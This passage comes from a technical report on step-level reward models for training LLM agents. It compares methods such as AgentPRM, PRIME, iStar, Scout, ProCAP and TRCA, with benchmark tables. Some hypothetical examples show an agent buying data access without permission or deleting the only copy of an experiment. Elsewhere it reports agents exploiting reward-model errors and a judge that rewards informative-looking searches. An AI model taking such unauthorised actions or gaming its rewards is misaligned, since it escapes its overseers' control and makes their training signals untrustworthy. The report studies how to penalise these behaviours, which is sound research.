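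Noisy labels can also make an agent lose skills it already has. In one experiment with only 10,000 runs, an agent that started at 64% fell to 32% before recovering. Choudhury stabilised the training by blending each label with an estimate, based on many more runs, of how much the action would have helped an older, moderately good policy. With this change, the agent reached 82%.

### Passing predictions backwards

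If only one run passes through a step, the average is the result of that run, so a good step in a failed run gets a label of 0. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, reduces this noise by using the model's predictions for later steps. If a later step looks promising, the step that led to it was probably good too, even if the run failed.

Xi and colleagues train their AgentPRM in this way. Let Mₜ be the model's current prediction of the chance of success after the action at step t. The surprise at that step is

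δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

where rₜ is the reward from the environment, which is zero before the end, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The method adds up the surprises from step t onwards, with less weight on distant ones, and uses the sum to correct the earlier prediction:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Mₜ₋₁

Q̂ₜ is the new target for Mₜ. At the last step, the target is the outcome. The weight λ, which Xi and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how far the method looks ahead.

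Suppose the model gives the heat-pump report a 75% chance of success before the agent misreads the column, 60% after the misreading and 50% after the growth-rate calculation. The agent then finishes the report, which fails. If we don't discount, and use the outcome, 0, in place of a final prediction, the surprises are −0.15, −0.10 and −0.50. Their weighted sum is about −0.70, so the new target for the misreading is 0.75 − 0.70, or about 5%. One run moves the prediction only part of the way towards 5%, and runs in which the agent corrected the misreading raise it again.

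Xi and colleagues also train the model to get the change between steps right. Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

L = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term concerns the chance of success, which they call *promise*, and the second concerns *progress*. They set β to 1. The change in value shows how good an action was only if the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. They assume this, but it doesn't hold for a web search.

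They tested the method on an online shopping simulation (WebShop), a grid world with written instructions (BabyAI), and a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft). The PRM guided a 3-billion-parameter agent through a beam search that kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions from each. They compared the PRM with a model that learned only to judge whole runs and another that learned to predict the run's result from every step.

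| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, trained on expert runs | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with a model of whole runs | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model of each step's value | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The scores are success rates, except in BabyAI, where they are average rewards. AgentPRM was far ahead on two tasks and barely ahead on the third. When Xi and colleagues removed the progress term, performance fell. They also used each reward model to train agents by reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft, and the agents trained with AgentPRM improved more steadily.

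Labelling steps by repeated continuation took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as temporal-difference learning and led to somewhat worse results, such as 70.5 instead of 76.0 on WebShop. But the comparison used hard labels, so it doesn't show that temporal-difference learning would beat labels based on how many continuations succeed.

All three tasks were short, with at most 6 or 20 rounds. With λ at 0.95 and no discounting, the actual outcome makes up 77% of the target for a step five steps before the end, 36% at twenty steps, and 0.6% at a hundred. In a long task, the target for an early step would therefore consist almost entirely of the model's own predictions for later steps. Relying on these predictions gets around the fading of outcomes, as it did for a learner that can recognise a run's condition at every step. This works if the predictions are good, but if the model fails to recognise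 that a column has been misread, its predictions of success will be too high, and so will the targets for earlier steps.

### Reading a reward from two models

A third approach uses two copies of a language model, a fixed reference copy and one trained on outcomes. A step's reward depends on how much more probable the step is under the trained copy than under the reference copy. This approach needs neither continuations nor a separate predictor of value.

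Yuan and colleagues define the reward for a whole solution y as

r(y) = β log [π_new(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_new is the trained copy, π_ref is the reference copy and β sets the scale. Training adjusts π_new so that r is high for solutions with right answers and low for the others. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step:

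rₜ = β log [π_new(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps)]

These terms are the *implicit* step rewards. With β = 0.05, a step gets +0.020 if its probability is 30% under the trained copy and 20% under the reference copy, and −0.035 if those probabilities are 5% and 10%.

A sum can be divided in many ways, so this alone would not make each term a sensible score for its step. Yuan and colleagues prove something stronger. If qₜ is the sum of the first t terms, then

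qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference copy might continue after step t. The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward still to be expected, which makes it a value, and each step's reward is the change in that value.

The proof uses the fact that exp(r/β) is the ratio π_new(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging this ratio over continuations multiplies it by the reference copy's probability for each continuation, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. This leaves the ratio for the first t steps times the sum of the trained copy's probabilities for every possible continuation, and that sum is 1.

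The average gives extra weight to the best continuations. With a very large β it approaches the ordinary average, like a soft label, and with a very small β it approaches the maximum, like a hard label.

The theorem's proof doesn't depend on how the models were trained, though, so the equation holds for any two language models, including two that have learned nothing about the task. The theorem guarantees only that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own reward for the whole solution, not that this reward is right or that the model would score unfamiliar continuations correctly.

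As in GRPO, an action earns a positive reward if it appears more often in successes than in failures, whether or not it caused the successes. If the heat-pump agent always cites its sources in the runs where it also checks the column headings, the model can't learn from outcomes alone which habit deserves the reward.

In mathematics, the approach worked well with little computation. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then chose among finished solutions by comparing each one's lowest step reward. Their models beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, whose labelling and training took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve their models further.

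Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a training method, PRIME. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes its training cycle. The policy attempts each problem several times, and PRIME keeps only the problems that received both right and wrong answers. The implicit reward model learns from whether each answer was right, then scores every token, and the policy trains on a combination of these scores and the outcomes. Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over the model before reinforcement learning. This figure includes any gain that outcome rewards alone would have produced.

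### Implicit rewards for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents in a method called iStar, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. It scores a whole thought and action at once, because scores for single tokens became too noisy over many turns. It also learns from preferences between runs, so it doesn't need a verdict of right or wrong. For a better run τ⁺ and a worse run τ⁻ of the same task, training minimises

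−log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻))

where r is the log-ratio for a whole run and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability that τ⁺ is better. The reference copy is the agent's own previous version, so it changes as training proceeds. Web pages and other observations add nothing to the log-ratio, because the models only assign probabilities to the agent's text.

In each round, the agent produces a group of runs, a checker or judge ranks them, and the implicit model learns from the pairs. The agent then trains on

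A = A_run + α × A_step

where A_run compares the run's outcome with the rest of the group, A_step compares the step's reward with those of all steps in the group, and α balances the two.

Liu and colleagues compared this with training on outcomes alone, so their experiment is more informative about the value of step rewards than Choudhury's. They used WebShop and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. RLOO is closely related to GRPO and compares each attempt with the average of the others. The results are averages of three training runs.

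| Training method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not applicable |
| GiGPO, which compares actions from the same state | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The implicit step rewards raised RLOO's success rate by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. On WebShop, iStar matched RLOO's final score in roughly half the training steps, but its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. The learned rewards beat the step rewards built into VisualSokoban by 93.0% to 87.5%, with a single training run each.

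SOTOPIA, the third test, is closer to open-ended work. Two agents with private goals hold a conversation, and GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how well the trained agent achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, not 14% and 48% as Liu and colleagues describe them. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The method can therefore run without an exact checker, but the gains on this test were modest and were judged by a language model.

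### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, in the table above, scores actions without a reward model. It finds states that several runs of a task reached, then compares how the runs went after different actions from there. For example, if four runs reach the same puzzle position and only the two that push the left box succeed, that push gets a positive score. Differences between the runs before that position don't affect the comparison.

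Runs of a small puzzle often reach the same state because the puzzle has few positions, but conversations and research tasks have practically unlimited states. If a state is the whole history, and two runs have a 50% chance of taking the same action at each step, the chance that they still share a state after ten steps is about one in 1,000. Liu and colleagues therefore left GiGPO out of the SOTOPIA test.

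The problem appears even in ALFWorld, a fairly confined game. Choudhury tried training a PRM on pairs of actions from the same state, which should be easier to judge than single actions. This meant discarding states that the agent had visited only once, which left far fewer states. The resulting PRM was no better than the one trained on single actions.

A looser definition of a state would produce more matches, for example by grouping all heat-pump runs that have the same yearbook table open. But if one agent has already noted that the figures are shipments to wholesalers and another hasn't, the same next action has a different chance of success for each. The comparison would then credit the action for the effect of what the agent already knew.

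Developers can also create shared states deliberately by saving a situation and trying several actions from it. This is a form of repeated continuation, so it has the same drawbacks, including the need to restore the environment.

### Demonstrations and whole-answer scores

Where nobody can score the result, there may still be examples of good work. Choudhury's InversePRM learns step rewards from expert runs without any outcome scores. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, using the quantity

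Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and the action the current agent would take there. If Q is the total reward still to come, this difference is the reward for the present step alone. Training raises it for the expert's steps and lowers it for those of the agent's past versions. The agent then trains to achieve a high Q, produces new runs, and the cycle repeats.

Choudhury used 10,000 demonstrations from a stronger model that solved 91.0% of the ALFWorld games. An agent trained only to imitate them solved 63.4%. With InversePRM, the agent reached 82.8% after one cycle and 86.6% after two. Choudhury attributes the difference to practice, since an agent trained with InversePRM gets scores for its own actions in the environment, while the demonstrations don't show an imitator what to do after it leaves the expert's path.

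This method might suit market research, where there are experienced analysts even when exact checks don't exist. It needs a record of the analysts' individual searches, readings and calculations in a form the agent could reproduce, so finished reports would not be enough. It also rewards resemblance to the expert, which means that an unusual but better search gets a low score and any mistake the analysts regularly make gets a high one.

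In open-domain writing, a model that scores whole answers often exists already, and some methods distribute its scores over the parts of each answer. OpenPRM (ICLR 2025) does this for sentences. It merges sampled answers with similar beginnings into a tree, then passes the scores of the complete answers back to the sentences they share. Zhang describes a method called RED that scores individual tokens. It fits a linear model to the internal activity of an existing reward model to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. Training with these token scores worked better than giving every token equal credit. Both methods only redistribute the original model's scores, so if that model rewards a confident tone, confident sentences get the credit.

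### Explicit, implicit and prompted reward models

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of scoring an agent's work on the same nine tasks, which included web shopping, household and science simulations, text games, and tool use.

- Their *explicit* model learned values from a tree search. The search repeatedly picked a promising point, tried up to five actions there, ran the agent to the end, and averaged the results back up the tree.
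- Their *implicit* model learned a log-ratio from the outcomes of 16 runs per task.
- Their *prompted* judge was a language model with instructions but no training for the job.

Each method chose the best of five attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit and implicit models had trained on only three of the nine tasks. The table gives average scores across all nine tasks for the original agent, then separate scores on the three training tasks for an agent that had also learned from expert runs.

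| Choice among five attempts | All nine tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Implicit model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Explicit model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

The explicit model did best overall. The prompted judge did slightly worse than a single attempt, but it was a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do.

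The implicit model's weak results seem to conflict with the good results that Yuan and colleagues got in mathematics and Liu and colleagues got with agents. This may be partly because Xia and colleagues used much more computation to produce the explicit model's labels, and partly because some of the tasks were unfamiliar. On the three training tasks, the implicit model matched the explicit one on one task and was about five points behind on the other two. Across all nine tasks, including the six it wasn't trained on, it was seven points behind.

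An implicit reward model scores actions by their probabilities, and training on one task can distort those probabilities on others. When Xia and colleagues trained an agent on one task, its scores on the other two fell by between 8 and 44 points. When they instead trained an explicit reward model on one task, its effect on the others ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 16. An implicit reward model may get worse on other tasks as the agent did, since it also learns by changing the probabilities of particular actions. This matters less in iStar because the reward model keeps learning from the agent's latest runs of the same tasks.

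### Errors that come with the outcomes

All methods that learn step rewards from outcomes reproduce the errors of whoever or whatever judges those outcomes. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good heat-pump report and also half of the spoiled ones. If misreading the column lowers the true chance of success from 75% to 30%, the chance of acceptance falls only from 87.5% to 65%, so the step reward shows half the damage. If the reviewer never notices this kind of error, the step reward shows none of the damage. Running more continuations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

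Learning from preferences between runs requires somewhat less of the reviewer, because it is often easier to say which of two reports is better than whether one is faultless. But if both reports contain the same misread figure, the reviewer will choose between them on some other basis, such as the writing. The steps that improved the writing are then rewarded, and the misreading is neither rewarded nor penalized. Learning from demonstrations needs no reviewer, but it depends on the expert's accuracy in the same way.

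Values depend on the policy, so the scores also become outdated as training changes the agent. Choudhury therefore retrains the PRM in every cycle. An agent that drifts too far can start to exploit the PRM's errors. Outdated values can still be useful, however. The explicit model of Xia and colleagues, trained on runs by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raised the average score of the 70-billion-parameter one from 62.4 to 74.9. Apparently, much of what makes a position promising for a weak agent also makes it promising for a strong one.

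Because of this dependence, step rewards learned from outcomes will hardly discourage misreading if the heat-pump agent is reliable enough to repair nearly all its misreadings by checking a second source. The agent may therefore go on misreading columns, and when the second source is unavailable, the errors will go into the report.

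## How can a model learn to judge steps from labels, criteria and hindsight?

A language model that reads the column heading in the yearbook can in principle detect that the heat-pump agent misread it. Unlike a step reward learned from outcomes, it can mark the misreading as wrong no matter how often the agent recovers from it later. Such a judge usually writes out its reasoning about a step before scoring it. Developers have used human labels and written criteria to teach judges what to look for, and some show the judge how the run ended.

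### Training a judge on human labels

Rahman and colleagues, who found that frontier models rarely locate the first mistake in a long run, also trained their own 4-billion-parameter judge, *Scout*, from a small Qwen reasoning model. Scout reads a complete run, reasons about every step, and labels each one correct or incorrect.

The human annotators had labelled steps without explaining why. Rahman and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write the missing reasoning. If the verdicts in the text didn't match the labels exactly, Gemini had to write it again. This produced 2,416 explained runs, and Scout learned to imitate 1,904 of them. The method makes the verdicts match the human labels, but a model that is given the labels can also write a convincing argument for a wrong one.

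Scout then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote four analyses of each run and training favoured those that agreed best with the human labels. Agreement is hard to score because only about 9% of the steps in the collection are wrong, so a judge that never reports an error matches about 91% of the labels. But if every label had to match, almost every analysis of a long run would score zero, and the scores would not separate better analyses from worse ones.

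A common remedy is to measure recall separately for correct and wrong steps. R_c is the share of correct steps that the judge calls correct, and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it calls wrong. The table compares their average with their product for a failed run with 25 correct steps and 5 wrong ones.

| What the judge does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
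| Calls every step wrong | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags 12 steps at random (2 of them wrong) | 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Catches 2 mistakes, with 5 false alarms | 80% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Catches 4 mistakes, with 5 false alarms | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Under the average, any judge whose labels are unrelated to the steps scores about 0.5, including one that never flags a mistake. If that judge starts flagging steps, but at first flags good ones as often as bad ones, its score doesn't improve. Under the product, a judge that never flags a mistake scores zero, so even clumsy attempts to find mistakes score higher.

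Rahman and colleagues use the product as the main part of the reward for a failed run:

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if Scout reports a mistake anywhere in the run, and 0 otherwise. This gives Scout some credit for detecting a mistake before it can find the step that contains it. R_i is undefined in a run without mistakes, so Scout gets 1 for calling every step correct and 0 for anything else.

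A judge that never flags a step would still earn the full reward on clean runs, which make up 55% of the collection. Training doesn't favor such a judge, because the training method, GRPO, compares only analyses of the same run. On a failed run, an analysis that catches an error scores higher than one that catches none. On a clean run, a single false alarm loses the whole reward, so a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good steps would earn it on only about 55% of 30-step clean runs.

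Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger frontier models on 258 runs kept out of training. They also used it for best-of-N selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer use in a terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. The success rate was 90.2% when Scout chose among five runs per task, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, where using Scout to choose among three runs per task raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the rate was 77.4%, or three fewer tasks out of 500, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt without a judge.

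Scout was trained on runs from these same families of benchmarks, so BixBench, a set of biological data analysis tasks, is the better test of transfer. Scout's training data included no biology, and using Scout to choose among 16 runs raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

To select runs, Scout scored each one by the probability that it would call the whole run correct. The results therefore show that a judge trained on step labels can pick good runs, but not how much the step labels contributed. Rahman and colleagues did not make the natural comparison with a model of the same size trained only on outcomes. They also did not train an agent against Scout's scores, though they suggest it.

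### Scoring steps against written criteria

Writing down what a good step looks like and having a model apply the description is cheaper than labelling 75,000 steps by hand. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, has a list of principles such as correctness, relevance and consistency. For each step, it picks the principles that apply, writes a short analysis, and awards points. The step's score s is the share of available points it earned, from 0 to 1.

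Adding such scores directly to the outcome reward made training unstable, so Xu and colleagues shift them according to the result:

rₜ = sₜ + R − 1

R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good search with a score of 0.8 gets +0.8 in a successful run and −0.2 in a failed one, while a poor search with a score of 0.3 gets +0.3 or −0.7. The good search always gets 0.5 more than the poor one, but no step gets a positive reward in a failed run, so an agent can't gain reward from high-scoring searches that lead to wrong answers. No step gets a negative reward in a successful run either, so the rule would not have penalised the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment and still solved its task.

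On three of the question sets, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 49.1% with the adjustment and 38.4% without it. An agent of the same size trained only on outcomes averaged 42.9%, so using unadjusted step rewards was worse than having no step rewards.

The quality of the judge also mattered, though returning usable scores may have mattered more than accuracy. On a test that Xu and colleagues built, their trained judge labelled only 61.3% of steps correctly, compared with 59.0% for the same model before training. But it nearly always returned a score in the required format, whereas untrained judges did so only 70% to 90% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered the question itself instead of assessing the step. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with step rewards from untrained models performed worse than the best agent trained on outcomes alone.

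*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. A language model writes 15 yes-or-no criteria for each benchmark before training starts, and ordinary code then applies them to every step. Five criteria detect new evidence, such as a product page that reveals a requested feature. Five detect useful execution, such as selecting the option the customer asked for. The other five detect invalid actions, such as clicking a button that isn't there or buying too early.

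The first step in a run to meet a criterion gets full credit, and later steps that meet it get a fifth as much. Without this discount, an agent could repeatedly earn full credit for meeting the same criterion. The agent loses credit for every invalid action.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for agents that fail most of the time. When they sampled runs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and in 85.6% of the groups every run failed, so GRPO had no successful runs to compare with the failures. Yet human annotators and a frontier model found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs. When an agent succeeds almost every time, GRPO has few failures to compare with the successes, and the experiments do not show whether the same criteria would still help.

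TRCA also compares actions taken from similar states, as the earlier method GiGPO does, so GiGPO is the fairest baseline for measuring what the criteria add. TRCA beat it by 4 to 5 percentage points on the household game ALFWorld and by 11 to 13 on the shopping simulation WebShop. On seven sets of search questions, TRCA led by 3.3 points with a 3-billion-parameter agent and by 1.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

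These results suggest that step rewards don't have to come from a learned model, since code computed all of the rewards. But the code relies on environments that give clear feedback about what has happened. In the heat-pump task, a program could check that a page was new or that a figure in the report appears somewhere in the yearbook. It would also accept the misread figure, because that figure does appear in the yearbook, though in the wrong column.

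### Capping the credit for a step that breaks a requirement

A step can be both useful and wrong, and a single score does not show this. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must remove a song from every playlist. The agent deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. ProCAP has a judge answer three questions about each step, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a credit.

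| Question | Possible labels | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Did the step achieve something new that lasts? (*progress*) | Progress / intermediate / regression | +0.5 / 0 / −0.6 |
| Did it make proper use of what the agent already knew? (*adaptation*) | Effective / intermediate or not applicable / misuse | +0.3 / 0 / −0.6 |
| Did it respect the task's requirements? (*compliance*) | Aligned / minor deviation / core violation | No cap / at most −0.2 / at most −0.9 |

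If p is the value for progress and a the value for adaptation, the rule first calculates

u = max(p, a, 0) + min(p, a, 0)

This keeps only the largest gain and the largest loss, so a step that makes progress by using information well earns 0.5 rather than 0.8. The rule then applies the compliance caps, and a program also caps the credit at −0.1 if the step produced an error message and at −0.5 if the agent repeated the same failing step word for word.

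Suppose the heat-pump agent saves a list of suppliers to its notes along with the sales table, but records units shipped as units installed even though it can see the heading. The list is lasting progress (+0.5) and the wrong reading is misuse (−0.6), so u is −0.1. The credit stays at −0.1 because no cap applies: nothing crashed, and the agent hasn't delivered anything that breaks the company's requirements. If the agent had also bought access to the yearbook without permission, that would be a core violation, and the credit would drop to −0.9 however useful the table was.

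ProCAP next subtracts the average credit in the group of runs and adds the result to the run's GRPO score. If six of eight runs succeed, ProCAP's version of GRPO gives each successful run +0.54. With an average credit of 0.2, steps in a successful run end up as follows:

| Step | Credit | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right table | +0.5 | +0.84 |
| Saves the suppliers but misreads the column | −0.1 | +0.24 |
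| Buys access without permission | −0.9 | −0.56 |

Training therefore discourages the unauthorised purchase even though the report succeeded, which Xu and colleagues' rule could not do. It still encourages the misreading, but less than it encourages the other steps.

As the agent improves, subtracting the average may discourage exploration that was rewarded earlier in training. In the experiments, the average credit rose over training to between 0.34 and 0.44. A sensible search that makes good use of earlier findings but turns up nothing gets a credit of 0.3, which is below average by then.

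In a silent group, where all runs have the same outcome, the step credits are the only training signal. This is attractive for a very reliable agent, but the agent then learns only from the judge's labels. Zhong and colleagues used an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, with its reasoning mode turned off. Its labels matched those of another AI system on 74.2% of 400 test steps, and the comparison included no human labels.

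Even so, ProCAP improved results considerably, and the pattern of gains fits its design. AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, groups its tasks into scenarios and counts a scenario only if the agent completes every task in it. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ProCAP completed only slightly more tasks than one trained with GRPO (51.5% against 49.4%), but many more scenarios (37.9% against 29.7%). One overlooked requirement is enough to fail a scenario, and the caps penalize such oversights. A rival method, TRIAGE, which gives each step a single label, averaged 44.5% across the benchmarks with the same agent, below the 46.3% of GRPO alone.

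### Judges for particular kinds of work

What makes a step good depends on the kind of work, and some developers train a separate judge for each kind. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge for agents that look for information on the web. The judge learned from *information gain*, which is progress measured by repeatedly continuing the task. It was trained to estimate this gain through reasoning and to rank the better of two steps higher. Because the measurements are noisy, training gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in gain.

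The judge also keeps an updated summary of the run and reads that instead of the full history. On three sets of questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent scored 47.2% when the judge read summaries and 39.5% when it read the full history, apparently because long web pages distract the judge as well as the agent.

When the judge chose among four candidate steps at each point, the Qwen agent's average score rose from 29.5% to 38.8%, and a specialised research agent's rose from 62.9% to 66.8%. On a smaller set of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 40.0% to 44.0%. A judge trained on the same data to output only "good" or "bad" raised the Qwen agent's score by just 1.5 points.

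On one set of questions, the gain grew to 8.9 points with eight candidates but shrank with 16. Lee and colleagues found that the judge had begun to prefer steps that looked informative over steps that simply gave the right answer, so the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps. They did not use the judge to train agents, because of the computation required.

DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' judge for data analysis, is equally small, but it can run its own code over several rounds to inspect the agent's files before scoring a step. This lets it look for silent errors, such as the risk zone missing from the map. It also distinguishes mistakes that an agent can correct from mistakes that ruin the analysis. Qiu and colleagues trained it on more than 7,000 examples. Using it to choose among several attempts improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep. Agents trained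 with its scores also did better than agents trained only on outcomes, reaching 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Universal Verifier*, which judges agents that operate a web browser. It is a set of detailed instructions for GPT-5.2, used without further training. GPT-5.2 first writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the criteria don't adapt to what the agent did. It then picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the criteria one by one. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra warranty in the shopping cart.

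The verifier scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. An agent that gives up after one try loses marks for both. The verifier scores parts of the task rather than single steps, though it also locates the step where each failure occurred.

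On 246 runs labelled by people, the verifier agreed with the outcome labels about as well as people agreed with each other. It passed only 1% of the failed runs in one sample and 8% in the other, but rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both. Two older verifiers improved only a little when given the same model, so most of the improvement came from the design. A coding agent that had to write the instructions from scratch got about 70% as far as the human expert in 5% of the time. When the agent started from the expert's version, it improved on that version.

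Rosset and colleagues then used the verifier to test the automatic checks that come with three web benchmarks. Those checks had passed between 23% and 72% of the runs that the verifier judged failed. Some of these disagreements may be the verifier's fault. Its error rates imply that in one sample, people had accepted about 30% of the runs it rejected. In the comparison that used the same agent and benchmark, the built-in check passed 25% of the rejected runs, which the verifier's excessive strictness could explain. Strictness can't plausibly explain the 60% and 72% on the WebVoyager benchmark, where many runs counted as successes must have failed. Training an agent on such checks, or on step rewards learned from them, therefore rewards many failed runs.

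### Judging a step after the result is known

A judge told that the heat-pump report failed because of its growth rate can work backwards to the misread column. According to Zhang and colleagues, HCAPO, a method from March 2026, uses this kind of hindsight reasoning to refine its estimate of each step's value after a run is complete.

In one comparison, HCAPO scored 8 to 9 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld but 1 to 3 points lower on WebShop. This may be because it is easier to see in hindsight which action helped to heat a mug in ALFWorld than which product page was worth opening in WebShop, but the comparison doesn't test this.

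Zhong and colleagues tested hindsight more directly by training the same 4-billion-parameter agent on AppWorld with different views of the run for the judge.

| What the judge saw besides the step itself | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (GRPO only) | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| Five earlier steps | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| Five earlier steps, with the agent's reasoning | 51.5% | 37.9% |
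| Five earlier and five later steps | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| Five earlier and five later steps, with the agent's reasoning | 49.7% | 29.2% |

Later steps helped when the judge saw only the agent's actions and their results. When it also saw the agent's reasoning, the later steps removed nearly all the benefit of having a judge. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the amount of text drew the judge's attention away from the step it was judging. Alternatively, the agent's later reasoning, which treats its earlier decisions as settled, may have biased the judge in their favour. Hindsight therefore doesn't reliably improve judgments. It also leads judges to confuse bad decisions with bad luck, as He and colleagues found when judges could read ahead, and it comes too late to stop a mistake during the run.

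### Letting the agent judge itself

If one model can judge another's steps, an agent might learn to judge its own and do without a separate reward model. Rahman and colleagues see this as the eventual aim, but the evidence so far is discouraging.

Lee and colleagues compared their judge with other methods, including choosing the candidate step in which the agent was most confident. This method raised the Qwen agent's average from 29.5% to 32.8% but lowered the stronger research agent's average from 62.9% to 55.0%. On data analysis tasks, Qiu and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter judge selected better attempts than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as its own reward model.

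An agent that misreads a column because it doesn't know how trade associations count heat pumps will probably approve the misreading when it checks its own work. A second model might not have the same gap in its knowledge. Noticing a mistake is also not enough to fix it. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether or not they had noticed them. Terminal agents recovered from 18% of those they noticed and 16% of those they missed. These figures may hide some of the benefit of noticing, because agents may mainly notice the mistakes that are hardest to repair. But a reward that an agent gives itself would still have to change what the agent does next to be useful.

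### Most of the gains come from tasks with checkable results

Each row of the following table shows how much training agents with step rewards improved results over training on outcomes alone.

| Source of the step rewards | Size of the agent | Tasks | Outcomes only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: trained 8B judge | 3B | Search questions | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| | 7B | Search questions | 38.1% | 40.0% |
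| TRCA: criteria applied by code | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 92.0% |
| | 1.5B | WebShop | 71.4% | 78.4% |
| | 7B | ALFWorld | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| | 7B | WebShop | 75.0% | 83.8% |
| HCAPO: hindsight | 1.5B | ALFWorld | 77.9% | 87.0% |
| | 1.5B | WebShop | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| | 7B | ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| | 7B | WebShop | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| ProCAP: untrained 27B judge | 4B | Apps and office work | 46.3% | 50.4% |
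| | 9B | Apps and office work | 55.2% | 65.1% |

All these agents are small, and even the best fails on about one task in 18. The gains show that step rewards help weak agents improve, but not that they can raise an agent's success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

Nearly all the tasks also have results that a program can check. The search questions have reference answers, ALFWorld and WebShop have built-in rules for success, and AppWorld tests what the agent has changed in the apps. Only the path is open-ended, since many searches can lead to the same answer. The questions in the PRInTS tests also have reference answers, but a language model compares the agent's answer with them. Scout's terminal and software tasks have automatic tests. The web tasks of Rosset and colleagues are more open, because reasonable users can disagree about whether a booking on a different website is acceptable. However,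 nobody has yet reported training an agent with the Universal Verifier's scores.

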